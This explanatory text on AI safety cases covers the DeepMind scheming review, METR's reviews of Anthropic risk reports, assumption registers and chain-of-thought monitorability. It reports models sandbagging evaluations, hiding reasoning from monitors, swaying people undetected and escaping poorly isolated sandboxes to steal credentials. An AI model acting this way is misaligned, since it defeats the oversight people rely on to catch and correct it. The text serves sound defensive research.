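More varied filters tend to block more harmless replies as well. If two filters each block 1% of harmless replies, together they block 1% if they always make the same mistakes and 2% if their mistakes never overlap. In the study of approval monitors, a method of combining monitors that accounted for shared information sources approved no unsafe items, while one that considered only model families had an unsafe rate of 39%. But the safer method also blocked 17% of good items.

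A less similar filter may also be weaker, particularly if the most accurate models do make the most similar mistakes. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more but is less correlated with the others. The company can choose between filters by running each candidate on the 100 drafts in which the model failed. If another vendor's filter misses 8% of disclosures both in general and in these drafts, it is better than the present one, which misses 5% in general but 20% in these drafts. If it misses 25% of these drafts, the company should keep its present filter, however different the new one is.

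A check written in ordinary code may be a less expensive alternative. It would compare each draft with the staff notes and block any draft that repeats eight consecutive words from them. This needs no second vendor and wouldn't fail for the same reasons as the language model, although an attacker could get past it by asking for a paraphrase. If it caught 15 of the 20 drafts that the filter missed, all three layers would fail together on five of the 1,000 prompts, or 0.5%. With so few failures, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, so the company would need more trials before launch.

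## Reviewing the safety argument for untested premises

Suppose the support company adds the check in ordinary code and repeats its tests. Ten of 3,000 attack prompts now get staff notes past all three layers, and a script fails all 600 times it tries to fetch another customer's record. These results are encouraging, but the company still needs an argument that they put it within its 1% limit. A reviewer checks that argument for premises that nobody has tested.

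### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case, or safety case, has five kinds of part, which might look like this for the support company.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement the company wants to establish | When a customer presses for confidential information, the assistant discloses it less than 1% of the time |
| Argument | The reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim | Confidential information can leak by only two routes, and both are rare |
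| Evidence | Test results, records and analyses | The 3,000 attack prompts and the 600 attempts to fetch a record |
| Context | The conditions the claim covers | The website, in English, with the present model, prompts and filter |
| Assumption | A statement the argument relies on without proving it | Real attackers are no more skilled than the people who wrote the test prompts |

In a longer case, the top claim rests on smaller claims, each with its own argument and evidence.

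Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a demanding method for writing and examining these cases. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its goal as confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Two of the rules they checked are useful for finding untested premises. The first requires each step in the argument to have a side-warrant, a stated reason why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. The second requires the writer to explain why each test result supports the claim it is attached to.

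In the support company's case, one side-warrant is that only two routes exist. This is false if the returns team still uses unfiltered drafts in its emails, and customers could then receive confidential text even if both tests went well.

A reviewer records each problem as a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer who received somebody else's invoice. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the discovery that the person marking the tests doesn't recognise a paraphrased note. Undercutting defeaters are easier to overlook because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

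### Working through a case

The reviewer first establishes what the argument claims and which system it covers. "Less than 1% of the time" could mean less than 1% of conversations or less than 1% of customers. At the measured rate of ten in 3,000, a customer who held 100 such conversations would have about a 28% chance of getting something confidential, if the attempts were independent. The reviewer also needs to know whether the system includes the mobile app and the returns team's emails.

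Next, the reviewer marks every inference and asks what supports it. Ten disclosures in 3,000 prompts give a 95% upper bound of about 0.57% for leaks of staff notes. No successes in 600 attempts give a bound of 0.5% for leaks of other customers' records. Each bound is below the limit, but their sum, 1.07%, is above it, so the tests don't yet support the claim. The company can easily fix this by running the script 3,000 times, because the second bound would fall to 0.1% if no attempt succeeded.

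The reviewer then lists defeaters, using the same techniques that reveal unwritten assumptions in a plan. For example, if the person marking the tests catches only half of the disclosures, the bound for staff notes doubles to about 1.1% and the claim fails again.

Some evidence could be wrong without affecting the conclusion. To find the evidence that matters, the reviewer takes each item in turn and asks whether the conclusion would still hold if that item had come out the other way. If the script had fetched another customer's record at every attempt, the company couldn't launch. If the vendor's security certificate had expired, the argument would be just as strong, because no step uses the certificate. The reviewer should spend little time on the certificate, even if it takes up ten pages.

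Finally, the reviewer builds a counter-case, which is the best available argument that the company should not launch. The reviewer might point out that the testers used each attack prompt once, but a customer who finds a prompt that works can post it online, and within a week most attacks might use it. The reviewer only has to show that the company's argument doesn't rule this out, not that it will happen. The company can then reply with evidence, perhaps that its staff can block a known prompt within an hour.

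### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
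2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, so the review is mostly about whether they are true.

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. For some, it was their first work on safety cases. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

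The reviewers first read the case separately, to avoid influencing each other. Their combined notes already contained many of their later findings. This suggests that several independent readers can find a lot fairly quickly, although the structured analysis probably made the findings more precise. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. Bloomfield also co-wrote the paper.

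DeepMind did not specify whether its claim covered only the language model or also the surrounding software, memory, tools and human overseers. "Internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers therefore drew their own model of the system, with 11 components. DeepMind's tests covered one of them, the language model. This is a serious gap because the other components can supply abilities that the language model lacks. A prompt may contain facts about the model's surroundings that it couldn't have worked out, and software that chains many harmless-looking actions can hide their combined effect.

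DeepMind also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind's first premise depends on a comparison with employees. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. Its diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" as support, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper.

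The reviewers offered two counter-examples to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike counts against the premise as they defined it. Neither incident needed stealth, but both were accidents, and a company may watch for sabotage more carefully than for mistakes. Still, one good counter-example is enough to refute the premise. The CrowdStrike failure also suggests that a model with access to the right update system might not need much stealth to cause severe harm.

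The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. AI agents can produce more work than people can review, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. According to the review, DeepMind's own tests found that models could sway people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

**Inferring incapability from test results.** The model did poorly on DeepMind's five tests of stealth and 11 tests of situational awareness. But in nine of the 11, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues count the 11 as about three distinct tests. If each distinct test doubled the odds that the model lacks the ability, 11 would multiply the odds by 2,048 and three by only eight. They also found that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it.

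A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To weigh a test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. In an invented example, a model without the ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model that has the ability and does its best fails 10% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the ability is absent, and it would raise the probability of absence from 50% to about 90%. If a capable model would sandbag half the time, it would fail 55% of the time. A failure would then be only about 1.7 times as likely if the ability were absent, and the probability of absence would rise from 50% to only 63%.

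Adding similar tests might not help, because a model that sandbags on one could sandbag on all of them. DeepMind's second premise is also less well supported than it looks. It holds if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness, but a model could hide both by sandbagging.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model didn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. They didn't publish numerical ratios in their main findings because the estimates would have been too subjective. The two reviewers who did this exercise found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs weren't directly useful.

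The review turns these objections into two counter-cases, one about the test results and one about human oversight. Another counter-case is that testing a product is never enough by itself. A developer would also have to show that it controls changes to the model, protects its testing software from tampering, and has competent staff with the authority to stop a release.

Some of these standards are very high. The reviewers argue that a system capable of severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion, which behavioural tests alone can't demonstrate. Probably no AI developer could meet that standard today, and the reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. If it was only research, the lack of a hazard log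 and risk targets is much less surprising.

The review does not include a reply from DeepMind, but DeepMind had anticipated much of the criticism. The reviewers credit it with ten of the 20 defeaters they list, including sandbagging, the speed of AI agents and the small, noisy human comparison groups. DeepMind considered these important but expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why the risk was acceptable. This objection is fair if the case supported a deployment decision, because acknowledging the defeaters did not resolve them.

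### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had much better access to the developer. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and an internal review of it, sent Anthropic written questions and spoke to staff. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

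An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. Some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had answered others privately, so the drop from six to three doesn't show how many problems Anthropic fixed.

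One minor issue is which evidence would reverse the conclusion. Anthropic gave several kinds of evidence for its claims without explaining their relative importance, and METR asked it to specify which evidence was critical. A significant issue is an untested premise. Anthropic had rated how complex an act of sabotage would have to be but had not explained how it arrived at the ratings. METR pointed out that the difficulty of poisoning training data, for example, probably depends on the company's precautions. If there were none, existing models might be able to do it.

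In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR found that Anthropic's new list of load-bearing claims omitted the 2025 report's claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. Anthropic's argument about sabotage at other companies still depended on this claim, because another developer might have weaker safeguards. METR could notice the omission because it had reviewed the earlier report.

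METR agreed that the risk was very low but had two major objections. Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to estimate that limit. It reported that none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had initially answered differently, and Anthropic said they changed their answers after it contacted them.

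Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems that had probably made the model look more capable than it was. The disclosure made the result slightly less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues.

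The survey came up again in May, in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest probability employees could choose was "below 50%", so Anthropic would have got the same reassuring result if all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance. The survey also described the capabilities as ones "we don't expect to see", which may have influenced the answers. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

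METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research. Evidence from public use isn't available before a release, so a company that made the same argument about a new model would have to rely much more heavily on the survey.

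The absence of known incidents is also weak evidence. In its summary of the March review, METR (2026) acknowledges that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But when Anthropic searched for hacking incidents in July, it missed one from January that involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and it came across those transcripts only in August. METR's statement was correct, because that incident happened in a test, not in public use, but the delay shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

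### The assurance checklist

Outside reviewers can't test every premise themselves. METR can measure how well a model performs a task, for example, but it may not be able to tell whether the developer trained the model to perform badly. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR introduced an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that the developer has to either confirm or decline to confirm, with a brief explanation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

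METR printed the version it gave Anthropic in an appendix to its October 2025 review. It asked whether Anthropic could confirm that

- it had not trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce a capability relevant to its safety thresholds;
- the model had no surprising features that METR didn't know about, such as learning during use or a notepad shared by many copies;
- the model didn't do especially large amounts of hidden computation between one visible token and the next;
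- it knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly clear, honest or innocent, such as training that rewarded or punished its content;
- it had not seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and had run monitoring that should have detected this;
- it knew of no particular reason why the test results would be misleading;
- it had shared all other information that researchers would consider essential for estimating the most the model could do;
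- METR's access was good enough to get results comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen;
- the model had no known capabilities that required tools or settings METR didn't have;
- METR could read the model's raw reasoning, not just a summary.

A developer that has never looked for a problem can truthfully answer that it knows of none. The question about deliberate underperformance avoids this by also asking about monitoring. The questions about misleading reasoning and test results would be stronger if they asked what the developer had done to check.

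A developer can also give a wrong answer in good faith, and a follow-up question can reveal the error. In response to the checklist, Anthropic initially indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. The correction mattered because monitors that read a model's reasoning are less reliable if training has taught the model to hide things.

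METR checked the answers in two other ways. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also arranged to interview employees who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview provides little reassurance, but the method is sensible, because a company will find it harder to mislead a reviewer if its staff answer the same questions separately.

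Readers have even less information because METR could not publish Anthropic's answers. Sato, commenting online on METR's behalf, said METR also removed details of the checklist and its specific language from the public GPT-5 report.

### Objections to safety cases and their reviews

The standard warning about safety cases is the Nimrod Review, which Charles Haddon-Cave completed for the British government in 2009. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod not long before, but it missed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that many of the people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. An independent adviser took part but did not prevent this.

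The Nimrod case shows how confirmation bias leads to paper compliance. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence, and if they already believe the conclusion, they may see little reason to look hard. METR used a mild form of the Nimrod reasoning when it treated months of uneventful public use as evidence, although it was open about this and still called Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

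Reviewers can counter this bias by trying to show that the system is unsafe, as Barrett and colleagues did with DeepMind's system. They can also form their own view of the dangers before they read the developer's. Barrett and colleagues recommend this, although they had read DeepMind's case before they worked out their own routes to harm. Looking for danger can create the opposite bias, since a reviewer who looks for defeaters will always find some. It helps to rank them by whether they would change the decision, as METR does by classing issues as minor, significant or critical. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and calling them "risk cases" to focus people's attention on risk.

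A harder problem is that reviewers depend on the developer for both information and permission to publish. In its March and May 2026 reviews, METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR (2026) also notes that its June post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. The developer may also decide whether a review happens at all. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the company's August report but had not.

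METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access to models from developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic made no changes to the October 2025 review, and in March 2026 METR reworded only one minor issue to protect confidential information. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove only sensitive information. All this makes interference less likely, but a reviewer who needs the company's cooperation next time may still soften a criticism without being asked.

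These arrangements also can't verify what the developer reports. For example, METR couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into its models. A checklist at least gets somebody to turn an unstated assumption into a specific statement that employees can contradict, though it is less useful if the company is prepared to lie.

There is also little evidence that reviews reduce harm. Barrett and colleagues don't report any change DeepMind made as a result of their work, and METR's issue counts mostly measure changes to documents. METR also reviewed the reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 after Anthropic had released the models, so it could not have stopped either release. The best sign of a practical effect is that Anthropic proposed steps to reduce the training pressure on future models' reasoning, as METR had recommended.

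The DeepMind review provides some evidence that outsiders can identify the right dangers. In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues described a researcher who tests an AI agent in a sandbox with excessive privileges and an open internet connection. The agent steals credentials and establishes itself on outside systems. They considered this moderately plausible. They also noted that the agent would need neither stealth nor situational awareness, so a model could pass all of DeepMind's tests and still do it. Three months later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations from test environments that weren't properly isolated.

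In this scenario, the reviewers, working mostly from public documents, described a kind of failure that had already happened at Anthropic without the company knowing. It was not a prediction, because it was one of many scenarios in the review and concerned a different developer. Somebody would still have had to run a boundary probe to prevent the later incidents, so a review is most useful if each serious defeater leads to a test, with a named person responsible for running it.

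Researchers could measure the value of reviews more directly by planting known errors in safety cases and counting how many each review method finds. They could also ask reviewers to list the premises they expect to fail, then compare those lists with later incidents.

### Language models as reviewers

Four person-months is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few weeks, so a faster method would be valuable. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) examined whether language models can review assurance cases. The researchers turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts based on them, and tested the prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most did fairly well, with DeepSeek-R1 the best, but the researchers concluded that people still needed to refine the results. Newer models would probably do better.

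Rules like these mostly check whether a case is well formed. A model applying them could probably have found several of the problems in DeepMind's case, such as the undefined terms and the missing side-warrants. But it can't find a fact that isn't in the material it reads. METR learned about the missing survey answer from its correspondence with Anthropic, and about the training pressure because Anthropic went back and checked. A safety case could contain both errors and still satisfy every structural rule.

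Language models may be more useful for suggesting defeaters and drafting counter-cases, since a person can discard a bad suggestion in a minute. The main danger is that the model reviewing the case may share blind spots with the model the case is about, or with a model that helped write it. METR advised Anthropic to use several different language models, and ideally have people check their judgments, for the similar task of scanning training environments for dangerous incentives. The same approach is sensible for safety cases.

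The support company can test a model before relying on it as a reviewer. It could plant 20 flaws in a copy of its own safety case, for example by deleting the assumption about attackers' skill or adding a conclusion about the mobile app, which nobody has tested. If the model finds 12, that suggests it misses about 40% of such flaws, though with only 20 planted, the true figure could be from about 19% to 64%. The company should also have people review the unaltered case and compare their findings with the model's, because the planted flaws will only include kinds that somebody at the company has already thought of.

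## Keeping the record of assumptions current

The support company's test results apply to one model, one set of prompts and one filter. When the vendor replaces the model, some of those results stop being evidence, and somebody has to know which ones. An assumption register is a maintained list of a system's assumptions, with enough detail about each for someone who didn't write the entry to recheck it.

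### One complete entry

The invented entry below belongs to an AI developer that tests its models' hacking skills with the misuse classifiers switched off.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The test network has no route to the internet |
| What depends on it | Permission to run models without classifiers, the claim that exercises can't harm outsiders, and the prompt telling the model it is offline |
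| Owner | Priya Shah, evaluation infrastructure (deputy: Tom Reed) |
| Evidence | A boundary probe tried five kinds of connection from each of 12 machine types, and all 60 attempts failed |
| Last test | 2 November 2026, on network configuration 41 |
| Signpost | The outer firewall records any outgoing traffic, or a transcript contains a reply from an outside address |
| Changes that trigger a retest | A new machine type, a changed firewall or name-lookup rule, a new service the network may contact, a new supplier, or a model that is much better at hacking |
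| Action if false | Stop every run, close the route, search all transcripts since the last clean test and warn anyone affected. The owner can't restart the runs alone. |

The owner should be a person, because two teams can each believe that the other is responsible, as Anthropic and Irregular may have done.

The date of the last test also limits how far back the developer has to search. If a probe gets through on 9 November, only the runs since the previous week's test are in doubt. Anthropic had no such date, so it had to search all its runs, which it could do only because it had stored the transcripts.

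The list of triggers includes name lookups and permitted services because both have failed in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped through a service that the sandbox was allowed to contact. The assumption of containment failed again in September when, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training reached the internet through misconfigured DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. This time the signpost worked, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

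A more capable model is on the list because it may find a route its predecessor missed, even if the network hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a continuous version of the retest, in which teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to reach the internet from inside.

It helps to agree beforehand on what to do, since people with a deadline will find reasons to continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a good rule that makes pausing the default. When an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

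### Signposts with thresholds

Some of Dewar's signposts are obvious when they happen, such as a vendor's retirement notice, but others are gradual and need to be measured. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, attached to a claim in a safety case. If the value is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false.

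The number of replies the support assistant sends without a filter verdict is an SPI if the company attaches it to the claim "the filter checks every reply" and sets the threshold at zero. Most numbers on a company's dashboard are not SPIs. How smoothly a car corners matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with crashes. Customer satisfaction with the support assistant is useful to know, but no safety claim depends on it.

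UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which give a warning beforehand. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. For the support assistant, confirmed disclosures are a lagging indicator, and the share of drafts that the filter blocks is a leading one. A sudden rise in that share probably means that the model is revealing more notes, even if none has reached a customer yet.

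A threshold above zero has to be calculated. In the company's last tests, 0.33% of attack prompts got staff notes past all three layers, and its limit is 1%. Suppose reviewers read 200 conversations a week in which a customer pressed for confidential information. If a single disclosure set off the alarm, it would go off in about half of all weeks even at the tested rate, and people would soon ignore it. With a threshold of three disclosures, it would go off in about 3% of weeks at the tested rate, or once or twice a year, and in about 94% of weeks if the true rate rose to 3%. At a rate of exactly 1%, however, it would go off in only about a third of weeks, so the company should also add up the results over several months.

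An SPI can show that a claim is false but not that it is true. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can fail while all its indicators look normal, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. They propose meta-SPIs, which monitor the indicators themselves. One meta-SPI detects any loss that occurs when no lower-level SPI has been violated. For example, if a customer complains about a disclosed note while every number on the support company's dashboard is normal, the company is missing an indicator, perhaps one for the returns team's emails.

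### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case links its claims to live measurements, so that when an indicator fails, it is immediately clear which part of the argument is no longer supported. In the hacking exercises, the claim that a model can't harm outsiders would be linked to the boundary probe. A script would run the probe before each exercise. If any attempt got through, the claim would fail, the permission that depends on it would lapse, and the exercise wouldn't start.

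Someone still has to decide how to respond. For cars, Ratiu and colleagues list three kinds of response: revising the safety case and its indicators, restricting operation, and changing the system. Restrictions range from lowering speed to grounding the whole fleet. The support company could similarly hold replies for human review, stop giving the model notes about fraud, or switch the assistant off.

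These ideas are most developed for automated vehicles. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) describes a regulatory lifecycle that uses data from vehicles in service to validate the assumptions in their safety cases. Even in this field, there is little evidence that SPIs work. Ratiu and colleagues call their paper initial work and write that the limitations of SPIs and the difficulty of using them on a large scale are not well studied.

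AI developers have put parts of a dynamic safety case into practice. OpenAI says it monitors its models' activity with a deadline for responding to alerts, repeatedly attacks its own isolation measures to test them, and has introduced safety cases. A complete dynamic safety case for an AI model, with live evidence supporting each important claim, still appears to be a proposal.

### Whether written reasoning shows what a model is doing

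Many monitors read a model's chain of thought. They rely on the assumption that a model planning to misbehave would reveal this in its written reasoning. This assumption belongs in a register because it can be true of one model but not the next, and ordinary training decisions can change whether it holds.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, in which information passes through a fixed series of layers to produce each token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model writes, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through that text. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Necessity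 is the stronger reason, because a model can more easily stop writing out reasoning it doesn't need to write than do without the text as working memory.

Neither reason guarantees much. The text could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the rest stays hidden, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as an additional layer and warn against a false sense of safety. They also describe four changes that could make the reasoning less informative, and each would make a sensible retest trigger:

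- the developer greatly increases training that rewards only correct final answers, so nothing keeps the reasoning in readable English;
- the developer rewards or penalises the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or more polite;
- training the final answers to look good also affects the reasoning, because the same weights produce both;
- a new architecture lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing anything.

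OpenAI's statements show how quickly the evidence can go out of date. In late 2025, its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability much. In March 2026, it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better at controlling its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The earlier findings may well have been right for the models tested. But a company that had copied them into its register without naming those models and listing retest triggers would have been relying on them for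 a model they didn't describe.

The architecture may have changed too. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, which send information through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts it cites worried more about other developers copying the technique and taking it further than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", which he thought confused reporting could start. According to the news site TNW (2026), people on both sides of the dispute had written the 2025 paper together. That paper recommended that developers consider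 whether to proceed with an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and document the decision if they deploy the model.

Signposts for this assumption already exist. OpenAI has added results from its monitorability tests to the system cards of several older models, back to o3, and released much of the test data and code so that other developers can report comparable figures. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a less expensive check, in which any capable language model rates the reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). High ratings would be reassuring, but an explanation could still look clear and complete while leaving out a bad motive.

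Setting a threshold is harder. Korbak and colleagues list as an open question how monitorable a model must be before its reasoning can serve as a load-bearing safeguard. Without an answer, a developer can see the score fall but has no agreed point at which to act. OpenAI released Astra despite the fall. That may have been reasonable, but a limit set before the results arrived would have been harder to dismiss. *Managing frontier AI risk* says OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. This at least allows it to return to an earlier version of a model, an option Korbak and colleagues suggest.

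For now, a register entry should list the developer's monitorability results as evidence that the reasoning is useful, not that it is complete. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that a robust safety case based on this kind of monitoring will first require significant technical advances. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluation company Apollo Research will soon place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including the assumption that "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

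### Reward code that read the reasoning by mistake

If a grader, the program or model that scores answers during training, can read the model's reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that raises its score. OpenAI has a policy against grading the reasoning for this reason. The assumption that graders can't see the reasoning needs its own entry because a single coding mistake can make it false.

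The assumption that training does not reward or penalise a model's chain of thought (CoT) failed repeatedly at Anthropic. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, summarises the company's disclosures. A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. A separate error had affected far fewer episodes of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities, and the problem came to light through METR's checklist.

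Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error when it first occurred would have taken a few hours, and that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, but arithmetic supports the first. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has only about a 0.02% chance of missing them all. The smaller error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes. This tests the assumption directly and could run on every new training environment.

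In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping the reasoning hidden from its graders. OpenAI then built a system to check and found that some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, had exposed the reasoning to graders. It found no clear loss of monitorability. The graders' scores hardly depended on whether they had access to the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

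Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He still has doubts about rare behaviour. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one of every 1,000 affected episodes and the grader penalised it each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score stayed the same. He considers harm of this general kind unlikely, at perhaps 3%, but OpenAI's published evidence can't rule it out. He also warns against focusing only on this error, because training on final answers, or on an earlier model's outputs, may affect the reasoning more.

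Redwood noted that Anthropic's risk report relied little on readable reasoning, so the errors only slightly weakened the report's argument. The same errors would matter far more to a developer whose main safeguard was a monitor that reads the reasoning. The "what depends on it" field should make this difference clear.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act contains the most explicit duties to record assumptions, but they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Under Article 10(2)(d), developers that train models on data must address how they formulate their assumptions, particularly about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. For example, a company that trains a recruitment model on old performance ratings assumes that the ratings measure how well people did their jobs. Annex IV requires technical documentation to include the main design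 choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, and Article 11 requires the developer to keep it up to date.

Neither Article 10(2)(d) nor Annex IV requires the developer to rank the assumptions by load or give each one a retest trigger, although the Act separately requires tests of the system as a whole. The duties are not yet in force, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. The support assistant probably isn't high-risk, so its operator would have none of these duties.

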